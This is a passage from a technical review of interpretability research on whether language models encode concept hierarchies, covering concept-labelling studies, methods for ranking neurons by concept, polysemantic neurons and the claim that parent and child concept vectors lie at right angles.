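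Madsen and colleagues arranged the concepts according to the Library of Congress Classification, a system for organising library books. The concepts occupy about 2,600 of its 6,517 nodes, and 38% of them fall under science. The classification gives each concept a parent, but its hierarchy is based on subjects rather than is-a relations. The path from baseball, for example, leads through ball games and sports to recreation, without passing through "athlete" or "person". The second stage may also have merged some real parent and child pairs, because it was meant to combine clusters that differed only in phrasing or granularity.

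### Do people recognise the Atlas concepts?

A language model can write a fluent name for an incoherent group of tags, so Madsen and colleagues also ran a study with people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed words that were unusually common in its chunks, using the measure

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

Here P(w | c) is the frequency of word w in chunks labelled with concept c, and P(w) is its frequency in all chunks. Nine annotators saw only these words. They named each list and rated how clearly it formed a concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of the responses, a borderline one in 27% and mostly noise in 17%.

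Eight annotators then rated how well different names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts, without knowing where each name came from.

| Name | Average rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas label | 3.98 |
| Name written by another annotator | 3.50 |
| Name of a concept with a similar vector | 2.72 |
| Name of a nearby concept in the taxonomy | 2.08 |

These results are good evidence that Atlas labels usually describe something people can recognise. The advantage over human names was smaller for less coherent word lists (0.22 points) than for the others (about 0.5), as one would expect if the labels depend on real patterns in the text. But the second part of the study covered only about 0.1% of the concepts. It also did not deliberately include broader or narrower versions of the correct name, so it doesn't show whether Atlas picks the right level of a hierarchy.

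### Keeping the label out of the wording

Language models can also write the examples for a probe. However, examples of a concept may differ from examples without it in style or sentence structure, which would let a probe succeed without detecting the concept. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *What are They Thinking?* by writing the examples in matched pairs.

The researchers collected 30,000 short passages from old books as templates. For each template they used, GPT-4o wrote one passage with the concept and one without it, both with the template's sentence structure. In one pair for "ambition", Jake aims to reach a million followers, while Sarah merely needs her followers to see something. A GPT-4o-based classifier then relabelled all the passages, and the researchers kept only pairs whose two passages received different labels. The classifier had reached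 over 90% accuracy on at least 360 hand-labelled passages. The final datasets cover ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, with between 8,296 and 15,350 examples each.

In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, a linear probe for ambition was 92% accurate. With randomised labels, accuracy fell to about 50%. But a probe on the average of the passage's token vectors, before the model adds any context, reached 87%. Although the templates control sentence structure, the choice of words still reveals most of the labels. This is partly unavoidable, since a passage about ambition is likely to contain words such as "aim" or "excel". The 92% is therefore only weak evidence for an abstract concept of ambition in the model.

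Abdelwahab and colleagues argue that context matters more in longer texts. They tested the probes on 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences expressed ambition. The output of a probe on the latest token rose and fell as expected, but the output of a probe on the average of all hidden states so far did not. But that average includes every earlier sentence, so it dilutes the two relevant ones. Averaging the context-free vectors within each sentence would be a fairer comparison.

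Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, controlled the words more strictly. They wanted vectors that push a model from one word towards a related one, such as from "hospital" to "clinic". GPT-4o wrote pairs of clue lists that share some words and differ in others. The list for "clinic" might be doctor, patient, outpatient and checkup, and the one for "hospital" doctor, patient, emergency and ward. Filters removed lists that contained either target word, a variant or near-synonym of it, or a vague word such as "thing". They also removed pairs whose two lists differed greatly in length. After these filters and further checks, only about 130 of every 500 pairs remained.

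Anyone using the lists to study hierarchies would need to change these filters. One filter removes near-synonyms, which Wang and colleagues define as words with a WordNet path similarity above 0.7. This measure is 1 divided by the number of concepts on the shortest path between two words, counting both ends. It is 1 for synonyms but only ½ for a parent and its child, so the filter could leave "athlete" as a clue for "baseball player". Another filter removes lists that a probe can't tell apart by their hidden states, so the remaining lists are unsuitable for testing whether the model distinguishes the two concepts.

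### Scoring a description

Researchers also use language models to describe individual neurons and SAE latents. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys methods for scoring these descriptions and sorts the methods into five groups. The last column of the table applies each group to the invented case of a neuron that responds only to baseball players but is described as "athletes".

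| Method | What it tests | Likely result for "athletes" |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | whether a second language model can predict the neuron's activity from the description | high score if the texts mention few other athletes |
| Input-based | whether the neuron responds to texts that fit the description and not to others | low score if the texts include golfers |
| Output-based | whether activating the neuron changes the model's output as described | low score if the output mentions only baseball |
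| Semantic similarity | whether the description has a similar vector to a known correct label | fairly high score |
| Human judgment | whether people find the description accurate and clear | acceptable but imprecise |

The most common way to score a description of a neuron is simulation, in which a second model uses the description to predict the neuron's activations. Feldhus and Kopf report that when GPT-4 described the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL in 2023, only about 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a short description is inadequate. The second model may also predict badly, or predict well because of its own knowledge rather than the description.

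The choice of test texts is especially important for hierarchies. Suppose the test for the baseball neuron has 100 texts about baseball players and 900 others, two of which mention golfers. The description "athletes" correctly predicts the neuron's activity on 998 of the 1,000 texts. If another 100 of the 900 were about golfers, it would be correct on only 898. A high score on random text is therefore little evidence that a description is at the right level of the hierarchy.

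Feldhus and Kopf distinguish two requirements for a description. It should cover everything a neuron responds to, and it should cover nothing else. "Athletes" fails the second requirement for the baseball neuron, while "baseball players" would fail the first for a neuron that responds to all athletes. Measuring both would show whether a label is too broad or too narrow, which a symmetric measure such as cosine similarity can't do.

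The survey also notes that language models often write overly general descriptions, and calls for research into such biases. If a model described separate neurons for baseball players, golfers and boxers all as "athletes", researchers could mistake these child concepts for evidence of the parent concept.

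## Choosing the neurons for a concept, from 2019

Researchers describe a neuron by looking for a concept that fits its activity. They have also started from a concept, such as "athlete", and ranked a model's neurons by how closely their activity matches it. These rankings allow another test of hierarchy. If a model represents baseball players as a kind of athlete, some of the top neurons for "athlete" should also be top neurons for "baseball player". Whether this overlap appears depends partly on the ranking method and on which other words the concept is compared with.

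### Five ways to rank neurons

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, which appeared at a 2019 conference, used the weights of a linear probe. They trained the probe to minimise

−Σᵢ log P(labelᵢ | hᵢ) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

where hᵢ is the hidden state of word i and θ stands for the probe's weights. The first term is the prediction error. The λ₁ term favours weights of exactly zero, so the probe relies on few neurons, while the λ₂ term spreads the weight over neurons that rise and fall together. Statisticians call this combination an elastic net. The neurons with the largest absolute weights for a label rank highest for it.

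The models were recurrent networks, not transformers. In an English translation model, the probe tagged parts of speech with 93.5% accuracy. Keeping only the top 10% of neurons and setting the rest to zero reduced accuracy to 69.8%, while keeping only the bottom 10% reduced it to 15.8%. But a probe retrained on the bottom 10% alone reached 80.6%, so low-ranked neurons also carry much of the information.

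If two neurons carry the same information, their weights depend on how the penalty divides it between them. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, avoided weights and scored sets of neurons by how well a probe could predict the label from them. They picked the best single neuron, then the neuron that added most to it, and so on. With an ordinary probe, choosing 50 of BERT's 768 neurons in this way would take more than 37,000 rounds of training. They therefore described the hidden states for each label v by a multivariate Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution:

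p(h | v) = N(μᵥ, Σᵥ)

Here μᵥ is the mean hidden state for the label, and the matrix Σᵥ describes how the neurons vary together. A probe for a subset of neurons uses only that subset's entries in μᵥ and Σᵥ, so one round of training is enough. For grammatical properties such as tense and number in 36 languages, adding more than about 35 BERT neurons brought little improvement. The method can miss informative neurons whose values don't follow a bell curve. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) also avoids training a separate probe for each subset, but does so by training one probe to work with any subset.

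The simplest method needs no probe at all. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, called it Probeless. For a concept C and a set of reference words R, the score of neuron n is

score(n, C) = mean of n over C − mean of n over R

Antverg and Belinkov used the absolute value of the difference, and with more than two labels they added up the differences between all pairs of labels. Some later studies keep the sign, so that a neuron ranks high only if its activation rises with the concept.

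In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained k-sparse probes, which are linear probes with at most k non-zero weights. With k = 1, the probe finds the single most useful neuron, and larger values of k show how much a group of neurons adds. They probed seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 properties. The neurons in their study are coordinates of the wide vector inside each feed-forward layer, whereas the BERT studies in this section use coordinates of the hidden state.

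In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, also known as *ExpertLens*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) treated each neuron as a separate detector of a concept. They ranked sentences by the neuron's activation, from highest to lowest, and scored the neuron by its average precision. To calculate this, they found the share of sentences about the concept up to and including each such sentence in the ranking, then averaged those shares. A perfect detector scores 1. The study used 400 sentences about each concept and 1,000 others, so a random ranking would score about 0.29. Neurons that scored above a threshold, usually 0.5, counted as "experts" on the concept.

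### Three neurons in two orders

The methods can disagree even in simple cases. The following table gives invented activations of three neurons for three baseball players and three other names, along with the neurons' scores for the concept "baseball player".

| | Baseball players | Golfer | Physicist | City | Mean difference | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 9, 9, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.83 |
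| Neuron B | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Neuron C | 5, 5, 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.64 |

The mean difference ranks the neurons A, C, B, while average precision ranks them B, A, C. Neuron A does not detect one of the players, but its strong response to the other two keeps its mean difference high. Neuron B separates the two groups perfectly but by a small margin, and the size of the margin does not affect average precision.

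Neuron C seems to detect athletes. If we replace the golfer with a second city, whose activations are 1, 1 and 0, neuron C has a mean difference of 5 and an average precision of 1, and ties for first place by either method. It would then look like a baseball neuron because the comparison would include no athletes from other sports.

Gurnee and colleagues describe this problem for politicians. If the data contain only people's names, a probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for politics in general. If the data contain politicians and random words, it can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for people. The negative examples for a child concept therefore need to include its siblings.

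### Judging a ranking apart from its probe

Researchers used to evaluate a ranking by giving its top neurons to the same probe that had produced it. Antverg and Belinkov separated the ranking from the probe by testing seven rankings, each with both a linear and a Gaussian probe. Three rankings came from probe weights, the Gaussian method and Probeless, three were the reverses of those, and one was random. The tests covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer in multilingual BERT.

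In almost half of these cases, the proper rankings did better than the random order, which did better than the reversed rankings, as expected. In the others, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian probe was more accurate with random neurons, or even with those ranked lowest, than the linear probe was with the neurons its own method ranked highest. In other cases the Gaussian probe failed, and the linear probe beat it with badly chosen neurons. The Gaussian probe was also less selective in Hewitt and Liang's sense, so some of its accuracy came from memorising words. For small sets of neurons, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian method's choice than with its own.

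To test whether the model uses the selected neurons, Antverg and Belinkov shifted their activations from the average for one label towards the average for another, such as from present to past tense. The intervention succeeded if the model produced the same word in a different form, such as "made" instead of "makes". Shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 succeeded in 37% of cases. Setting the same neurons to zero never changed the word's form and caused errors in only 1% of cases, so finding that deletion has little effect is weak evidence that a model ignores the deleted neurons.

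Probeless usually did worse than the other rankings in the probing tests but better in the interventions. For Spanish number in layer 12, it changed the form in 40% of cases by moving 80 neurons. The ranking by probe weights reached 23% with 150 neurons, and the Gaussian ranking reached 16% with 140. However, the intervention favours Probeless because it moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between two means, and Probeless selects the neurons with the largest difference. This bias does not affect the comparison between the other two rankings. The Gaussian ranking did better than the probe-weight ranking for small sets in probing but mostly worse in the interventions, which supports the conclusion that the most informative neurons need not be the ones a model uses.

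*Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) found a similar gap in Llama 3 8B. The study used average precision to find neurons for five personality traits, based on 60 questionnaire statements, then set the top 30% of neurons for a trait to extreme values. For some traits, this switched a probe's answer to the chosen trait in over 80% of cases. The model's own answers shifted by at most about 50%, and more often to a trait that was neither the original nor the intended one. Even this large intervention had only a moderate effect on the output, which suggests that a change in a probe's reading is a poor substitute for a change in the model's answers.

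### How far the methods agree

Nobody knows the correct neurons for a concept, and a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to them. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) found that a classifier identified parts of speech with an accuracy of 0.92 using 100 random BERT neurons, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 using 100 neurons from a ranking. They proposed scoring ranking methods by agreement instead. For each method, they combined the other methods' rankings into one with a voting rule, then measured how much the method's top neurons overlapped with the combined list. The overlap is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

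| Method | Overlap with the combined list |
|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.53 |
| Probe weights, elastic net | 0.51 |
| Probe weights, λ₁ term only | 0.47 |
| Thresholded activations | 0.37 |
| Probe weights, λ₂ term only | 0.36 |
| Gaussian | 0.17 |
| Random | 0.02 |

These figures are for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over three layers and over lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons. The closest pair, Probeless and the elastic net, shared 66% of their top neurons, even though Probeless compares averages and the elastic net trains a classifier. This overlap makes it less likely that the neurons are an artifact of one method.

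Still, three of the six methods are the same linear probe with different penalties, and their similar votes help determine the consensus. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this can distort the result, and that a method which found different but equally good neurons would get a low score. This may be part of the Gaussian method's problem. At each step it selects a neuron that adds new information, so it tends to skip near-copies of neurons it already has, whereas Probeless scores each neuron separately and can collect many copies. Agreement between methods also doesn't show that a model uses the neurons.

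### The neurons of a parent and its children

The idea that shared neurons reveal a hierarchy goes back to the first of these studies, by Dalvi and colleagues. They found that all types of adjective shared some neurons, while other neurons were specific to comparatives or superlatives. They concluded that the model recognises a hierarchy of linguistic properties. They did not report how many neurons unrelated tags shared, so the size of the effect is unclear.

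Mousi and colleagues used ChatGPT's cluster labels to make the comparison more detailed. In a BERT model fine-tuned to tag parts of speech, they found 17 clusters of adverbs, such as adverbs of frequency and of degree. They pooled these clusters into one broad concept, used the signed version of Probeless to rank the neurons for that concept and for each cluster, and compared the top ten neurons from each ranking. They did the same for nouns, numbers and adjectives.

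| Broad concept | Number of subconcepts | Average overlap of the top ten | Average number of subconcept lists per top neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | 17 | 0.36 | 6.1 |
| Nouns | 13 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| Numbers | 17 | 0.23 | 3.9 |
| Adjectives | 17 | 0.21 | 3.6 |

The last column is the product of the two before it and gives the average number of subconcept lists in which a top neuron of the broad concept appears. The overlap also varied within each group. For nouns, it was 0.6 for a cluster about industries and 0.1 for one about professions.

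Two random lists of ten out of 768 neurons would have an average overlap of only 0.013. But this is too low a bar, because the broad concept consists of the subconcepts. Suppose a parent concept P is made up of children C₁, C₂ and so on, and wᵢ is the share of P's words that belong to Cᵢ. The mean activation over P is then the weighted average of the means over its children:

mean(P) = Σᵢ wᵢ mean(Cᵢ)

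If all the concepts have the same reference words, the same number is subtracted from every mean. Since the shares add up to 1,

score(n, P) = Σᵢ wᵢ score(n, Cᵢ)

The parent's score is therefore the weighted average of its children's scores. This holds for any group of clusters, even unrelated ones. A neuron that scores 8 for baseball players and 0 for rivers scores 4 for a concept made up of equal numbers of both. If no other neuron scores higher than 3 for either group, this neuron ranks first for both baseball players and the meaningless combination.

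The argument still works if the reference for each concept is all the words outside it. In a corpus of T words, the score for a concept of size s is then T/(T − s) times the difference between the concept's mean and the mean of the whole corpus. The factor is the same for every neuron, so it doesn't change their order. If each concept had its own random sample of reference words, the equation would hold approximately.

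Arithmetic explains only part of the overlap. If the 17 adverb lists had no neurons in common, each of the parent's top neurons could appear in only one of them, and the average overlap could not exceed 1/17 (0.06). The actual figure is 0.36, so the lists share neurons. However, the shared neurons may have little to do with adverbs. Probeless does not adjust for how much a neuron varies, so if a few neurons vary much more than the rest, they could have large mean differences for many kinds of words.

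A good control would pool 17 random clusters of the same sizes, rank the neurons for this union, and compute the same overlap. Repeating this many times would show what overlap to expect without a common parent. If random unions reached 0.3, the 0.36 would be only weak evidence that the adverbs belong together. Mousi and colleagues did not report such a control. Even an overlap clearly above that of random unions would not show that BERT had learned the hierarchy from raw text, because fine-tuning had taught this model to recognise adverbs as a class.

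### A parent with its own sentences

Fedzechkina and colleagues avoided this arithmetic. They had a language model write separate sentences about "animal" instead of pooling sentences about dogs, cats, horses and cheetahs. They then took the neurons that were experts on all four members of a domain and calculated how many were also experts on the domain. The table shows four of the ten domains for Pythia 12B. For the first control, they assigned randomly chosen members to each domain, and for the second, they swapped in a set from another domain.

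| Domain | Real members | Random members | Members of another domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 75.8% | 9.2% | 12.7% |
| Vehicle | 73.6% | 6.1% | 14.6% |
| Animal | 42.5% | 0.6% | 8.3% |
| Occupation | 32.3% | 2.6% | 5.7% |

The differences are large, and the second control is good because it keeps the children together and changes only their parent. These results are much better evidence of a connection between parent and child than the overlap for adverbs.

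It is less clear that the connection is an is-a relation. Sentences about animals in general often mention dogs or horses, so a neuron that responds to this vocabulary could be an expert on all five concepts. A word such as "veterinarian" might therefore pass the same test, although a dog isn't a kind of veterinarian. The researchers also found a correlation of 0.79 between the overlap of two concepts' experts and people's ratings of how similar or related the concepts are. Siblings such as "dog" and "cat" shared more experts with each other than either did with "animal". Both results suggest that overlap mostly measures relatedness, which is the same in both directions.

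The choice of negative examples also contributes to the overlap. The negative sentences for "dog" were drawn from sentences about other concepts, few of which are animals. A neuron that responds equally to all animals could therefore easily qualify as a dog expert, as neuron C did once the golfer was gone. Harada and Hamada instead used the statements about the other four personality traits as negatives for each trait, so a neuron that ranked high for one trait could hardly rank high for another. As a result, the top neurons of different traits overlapped far less than chance would predict. Sibling concepts in the same model could thus seem to share many or few neurons, depending on whether the siblings were among the negatives.

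Fedzechkina and colleagues considered activating the shared neurons to see whether the model would start to write about animals, but they decided against it because they expected the result to depend too much on how many neurons they chose.

### Is the athlete detector a list of sports?

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in Pythia that respond to the names of particular types of athletes. They describe three ways a model could represent athletes in general. It could have a single neuron for them. It could use several neurons that each respond to many unrelated things but together identify athletes. Or it could have separate neurons for each sport and represent "athlete" only as a list of those sports.

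A sparse probe with several neurons could do well in either of the last two cases. To tell them apart, one can check which neurons are active together. If the concept is a list, a baseball player activates the baseball neuron but not the others. A combination of several unspecific neurons works only if they are active for the same athlete.

When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation of their athlete neurons for every token in the vocabulary, they found that most responded to anything about a sport, not just to its players. A baseball stadium, for example, would activate the baseball neuron. The supposed hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. These neurons correspond to topics, as the sports labels in BERT ConceptNet do.

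Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to a person's gender and to whether the person is alive. They suggest that a model could also combine properties by activating several neurons at once, such as three for "living female soccer player". This would resemble inheritance in WordNet. But a probe with three neurons would succeed here too, so we can infer little from the number of neurons about how the concepts are related.

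Precision and recall can hint at a single neuron's level in a hierarchy, much as they do for a description. An athlete neuron used to detect baseball players would have high recall but low precision, while a baseball neuron used to detect athletes would have high precision but low recall. However, a neuron that responds to both baseball players and chemical formulas would also have high recall and low precision as a detector for baseball players, so researchers have to examine the false alarms.

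The neurons for a parent concept may also change with the size of the model. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, programming constants and shouting. If "athlete" split in the same way, a search for a single "athlete" neuron would fail in the larger model, even if that model encoded more about athletes.

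### Neurons that respond to several things

The most common way to interpret a neuron is to read the texts that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how misleading this can be. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer asked about the meaning of songs. In text from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and reported a historical event. In novels, they described people taking out objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie.

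The researchers looked at the top ten sentences for various neurons, separately in each of four text collections. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. But neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions in the space of hidden states also had patterns in 82% of their sets, so a clear pattern is no evidence that a neuron has a special role.

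Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion by the arrangement of the hidden states. Similar sentences lie close together, and each corpus occupies its own region. The sentences in a corpus that lie furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and have something in common. In a study of hierarchical concepts, a neuron whose top texts in a sports corpus are all about baseball players could have top texts about something else entirely in another corpus. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing several corpora and examining weaker activations too.

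Such neurons also make it hard to change one concept without affecting others. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) set the top 30% of neurons for one emotion to zero in a GPT-2 model that classified texts by emotion. Accuracy fell by 59 percentage points for that emotion and by 30 points for the others. For positive and negative film reviews, the two classes shared more than 60% of their top neurons, whereas two random selections of 30% would share about 30%. Part of the excess probably comes from the ranking, which chose the neurons with the highest activations for each class. A neuron that is always highly active ranks near the top for every class, even if it distinguishes none of them.

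Haider and colleagues argue for interpreting ranges of a neuron's activation instead of the whole neuron. They found that a neuron's values for each class roughly follow a bell curve, and that the curves of different classes often have different centres. Their method, NeuronLens, calculates the range that covers about 98.8% of the values for a class and sets the neuron to zero only when its value falls within this range. The effect on the target class was about as large as when the whole neuron was set to zero, while the damage to other classes fell by up to 25 percentage points. Not every neuron has separable ranges. In a model for news topics, neuron 480 had partly separate ranges for the different topics, but the ranges of neuron 675 overlapped completely. Sparse autoencoders are another approach, which replaces neurons with a larger set of learned units.

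Haider and colleagues tested classes such as emotions and news topics, none of which was the parent of another. Ranges may work less well for parent classes. In an invented example, a neuron's values centre on 0 for physicists, 2 for baseball players and 6 for golfers, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The 98.8% ranges extend 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.75, either side of the mean, so they do not overlap. But pooling equal numbers of baseball players and golfers as "athletes" gives a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 2, so the same formula gives a range from about −1 to 9. That range includes nearly all the physicists, even though the neuron separates the three professions well.

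## The claim that hierarchy appears as right angles, 2024 to 2025

Researchers who rank neurons look for concepts along the coordinates of a vector, but a model could represent a concept along any direction. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) allowed concept vectors to point in any direction and argued that the vector for a child concept equals the vector for its parent plus a vector at right angles to the parent's. They derived this claim from an assumption about how a concept vector should affect a model's output, then tested it on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. An early version of the paper won first prize at a workshop in 2024. Soon afterwards, critics used lists of unrelated words to produce plots much like the paper's.

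### Why an angle needs a definition

The theory covers only the last step of a language model, the softmax over the vocabulary:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

Here λ(x) is the context vector, the final hidden state after the text x, and γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y. The sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. The probabilities depend on inner products between a context vector and the unembedding vectors, but not on the angle between two unembedding vectors.

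Suppose two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, and the context vector is (2, 3). Their scores are 2 and 5. If we change the tokens' vectors to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, and the context vector to (2, 5), the scores are still 2 and 5. Changing every context vector (a, b) to (a, a + b) keeps all the scores the same, so the model behaves exactly as before. A right angle between two concepts is therefore meaningful only after we choose how to measure angles.

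Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, based this decision on meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. A text can switch from English to French, for example, without changing the sex of the person it describes. Their "causal inner product" is a way of measuring angles that puts such concepts at right angles. They estimate it by whitening the unembedding vectors:

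g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

Subtracting the mean centres the vocabulary on zero. The matrix then stretches some directions and squeezes others so that the tokens have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The context vectors undergo the opposite change, so the probabilities stay the same. The token vectors in the rest of this section are whitened.

### A push towards "animal"

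The 2023 paper dealt with pairs of opposites such as male and female. "Animal" has no natural opposite and has concepts below it, so Park and colleagues added a requirement. Adding the "animal" vector to a context vector should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. If it did favour mammals, the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

This requirement is strict. Adding a vector ℓ to the context raises the score of each token y by ℓ·g(y). If the score of "dog" rises by 3 and that of "parrot" by 2, the odds of "dog" against "parrot" grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. To leave those odds alone, the vector must raise the scores of all animal words by the same amount. By the same argument, it must change the scores of all other words equally, and a suitable choice of origin makes that change zero. For a direction u of length 1, the theorem therefore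 says

u·g(y) = b if y is an animal word, and 0 if it is not

where b is a positive constant. Park and colleagues use b as the length of the concept vector, so ℓ(animal) = b·u. Without a definite length, it would make no sense to subtract one concept vector from another.

The theorem assumes that such a vector exists. Park and colleagues don't expect training to produce one exactly, and predict only that animal words will cluster near b and other words near 0. The ideal still does not account for typicality. A robin and an ostrich would be birds to exactly the same degree, but people are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird.

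### Four statements about right angles

From this definition Park and colleagues derive four statements, given here for their main example:

1. ℓ(animal) is perpendicular to ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal).
2. ℓ(animal) is perpendicular to ℓ(bird) − ℓ(mammal).
3. ℓ(animal) − ℓ(plant) is perpendicular to ℓ(bird) − ℓ(mammal).
4. ℓ(animal) − ℓ(organism) is perpendicular to ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal).

To prove the first statement, we add ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal) to a context. Words for non-animals have an inner product of 0 with both ℓ(mammal) and ℓ(animal), so their scores don't change. Only the relative probability of mammals and other animals changes. Adding ℓ(animal) must not affect that relative probability, so under the causal inner product ℓ(animal) is perpendicular to ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal). Applying the first statement to birds and to mammals and subtracting gives the second. The third holds because a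 shift from plants to animals must not change the relative probability of birds and mammals either. The fourth follows from the first by Pythagoras's theorem.

On Babe Ruth's path, the statements give v₁ for person, v₁ + v₂ for athlete and v₁ + v₂ + v₃ for baseball player. Shimaoka and colleagues had built the same sums into their classifier of entity types, but here v₁, v₂ and v₃ are all perpendicular to each other. Park and colleagues claim that a language model develops this structure without anyone building it in.

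The theory also predicts that concepts close together in the hierarchy have similar vectors, so the vectors for a parent and its child are not at right angles to each other. If each addition has length 1, the cosine between "athlete" and "baseball player" is 0.82. It is 0.67 between "baseball player" and "golfer", which share v₁ and v₂, and 0.33 between "baseball player" and "physicist", which share only v₁.

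The concept vectors for a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, form the corners of a shape. Park and colleagues prove that if the model can vary the probabilities of the alternatives independently, this shape is a simplex, which is a triangle for three concepts and a tetrahedron for four.

### Estimating 957 concept vectors

For the tests, Park and colleagues treated each WordNet synset as a concept and collected all the words in it and in the synsets below it. They added plurals, verb tenses and versions with and without a capital letter, and kept synsets with at least 50 words that are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun and 364 verb synsets. They merged any synset that had only one child with that child, and used only one parent where a synset had several.

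The estimate of a concept vector should give all the concept's words a similar, high projection. Park and colleagues use a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating groups:

u = Σ⁺μ / ‖Σ⁺μ‖
ℓ = (u·μ) u

Here μ is the mean of the concept's token vectors, Σ is their covariance matrix, and Σ⁺ is its pseudo-inverse. The formula gives more weight to coordinates on which the words vary less. If the words average 4 on one coordinate with a variance of 4, and 2 on another with a variance of 0.25, the second gets eight times the weight of the first, although its mean is lower. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* notes that the estimate is the mean if the words vary equally in all directions.

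Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 coordinates, so Σ contains about 2.1 million different numbers, and some concepts have only 50 words to estimate them from. Park and colleagues therefore used the Ledoit–Wolf method, which moves an unreliable estimate of Σ towards a simpler one. They also tried the plain mean, but the projections of a concept's words onto the mean varied more.

### Words left out of the estimate

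Park and colleagues first tested whether concept vectors exist. They estimated each vector from 70% of the concept's words and projected the other 30% onto it, dividing by the vector's squared length so that the theory predicts a score of 1 for members of the concept and 0 for other words. For most of the noun concepts, the left-out words scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the token vectors, so that "dog" might get the vector for "France", the left-out words' scores fell to about 0. Results were similar for verbs, and for nouns in Llama-3 8B.

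This is good evidence that words of one category share something in their unembedding vectors, but the test may be easier than it appears. A concept's list can include "dog", "dogs", "Dog" and "Dogs", whose vectors are probably similar. If the split treats them as separate words, as the description suggests, there is a 97% chance that at least one of a left-out form's three variants is among the 70%. Shuffling also destroys the similarity between variants, so it doesn't control for this. Cao and colleagues had excluded all inflected forms of their test words for this reason.

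The test also holds out random words rather than whole branches of the taxonomy, so the vector for "animal" could still encode a list of kinds of animals.

### The change in scores

Park and colleagues also tested the requirement that a push towards a parent concept must not favour one of its children. They took the vector for a contrast between two parents, such as plant and animal, and calculated how much adding it shifts the score difference between pairs of words. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of this shift over all pairs.

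| Push | Change between the two parents | Children compared | Change between the two children |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal and reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal and food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete and player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170, while a change of −0.06 leaves the average odds between mammal and reptile words almost unchanged. On average, the push has the effect the theory requires.

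The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because adding a random vector would pass this half of the test too. If the added vectors have length 1, a random one would change the difference between two random words by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The changes between children have nearly the same spread, so individual pairs do shift. In the third row, the lists for "athlete" and "player" also overlap, because WordNet places baseball players under both. A word such as "pitcher" counts on both sides and moves the average towards zero.

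The large changes between parents are more informative, although Park and colleagues estimated these vectors from the full word lists and then measured the effect on the same words. They also didn't generate any text. Adding a vector changes the difference between two tokens' scores by the inner product of that vector with the difference between the two token vectors, whatever the context.

### Right angles for feelings and nonsense

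To test the central claim, Park and colleagues calculated the cosine between each parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors. It was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy, as the first statement predicts. The cosines for the fourth statement were also close to 0. Without whitening, the vectors were no longer at right angles.

A 2024 blog post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, challenged this claim by applying Park and colleagues' code to two sets of categories written by ChatGPT. One set contained emotions, such as joy and sadness. The other contained five lists of about a hundred unrelated words, the first starting with toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus and submarine. The plots showed the same right angles and simplices for the nonsense lists as for animals. The post also found that joy words were spread around zero on the sadness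 axis, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

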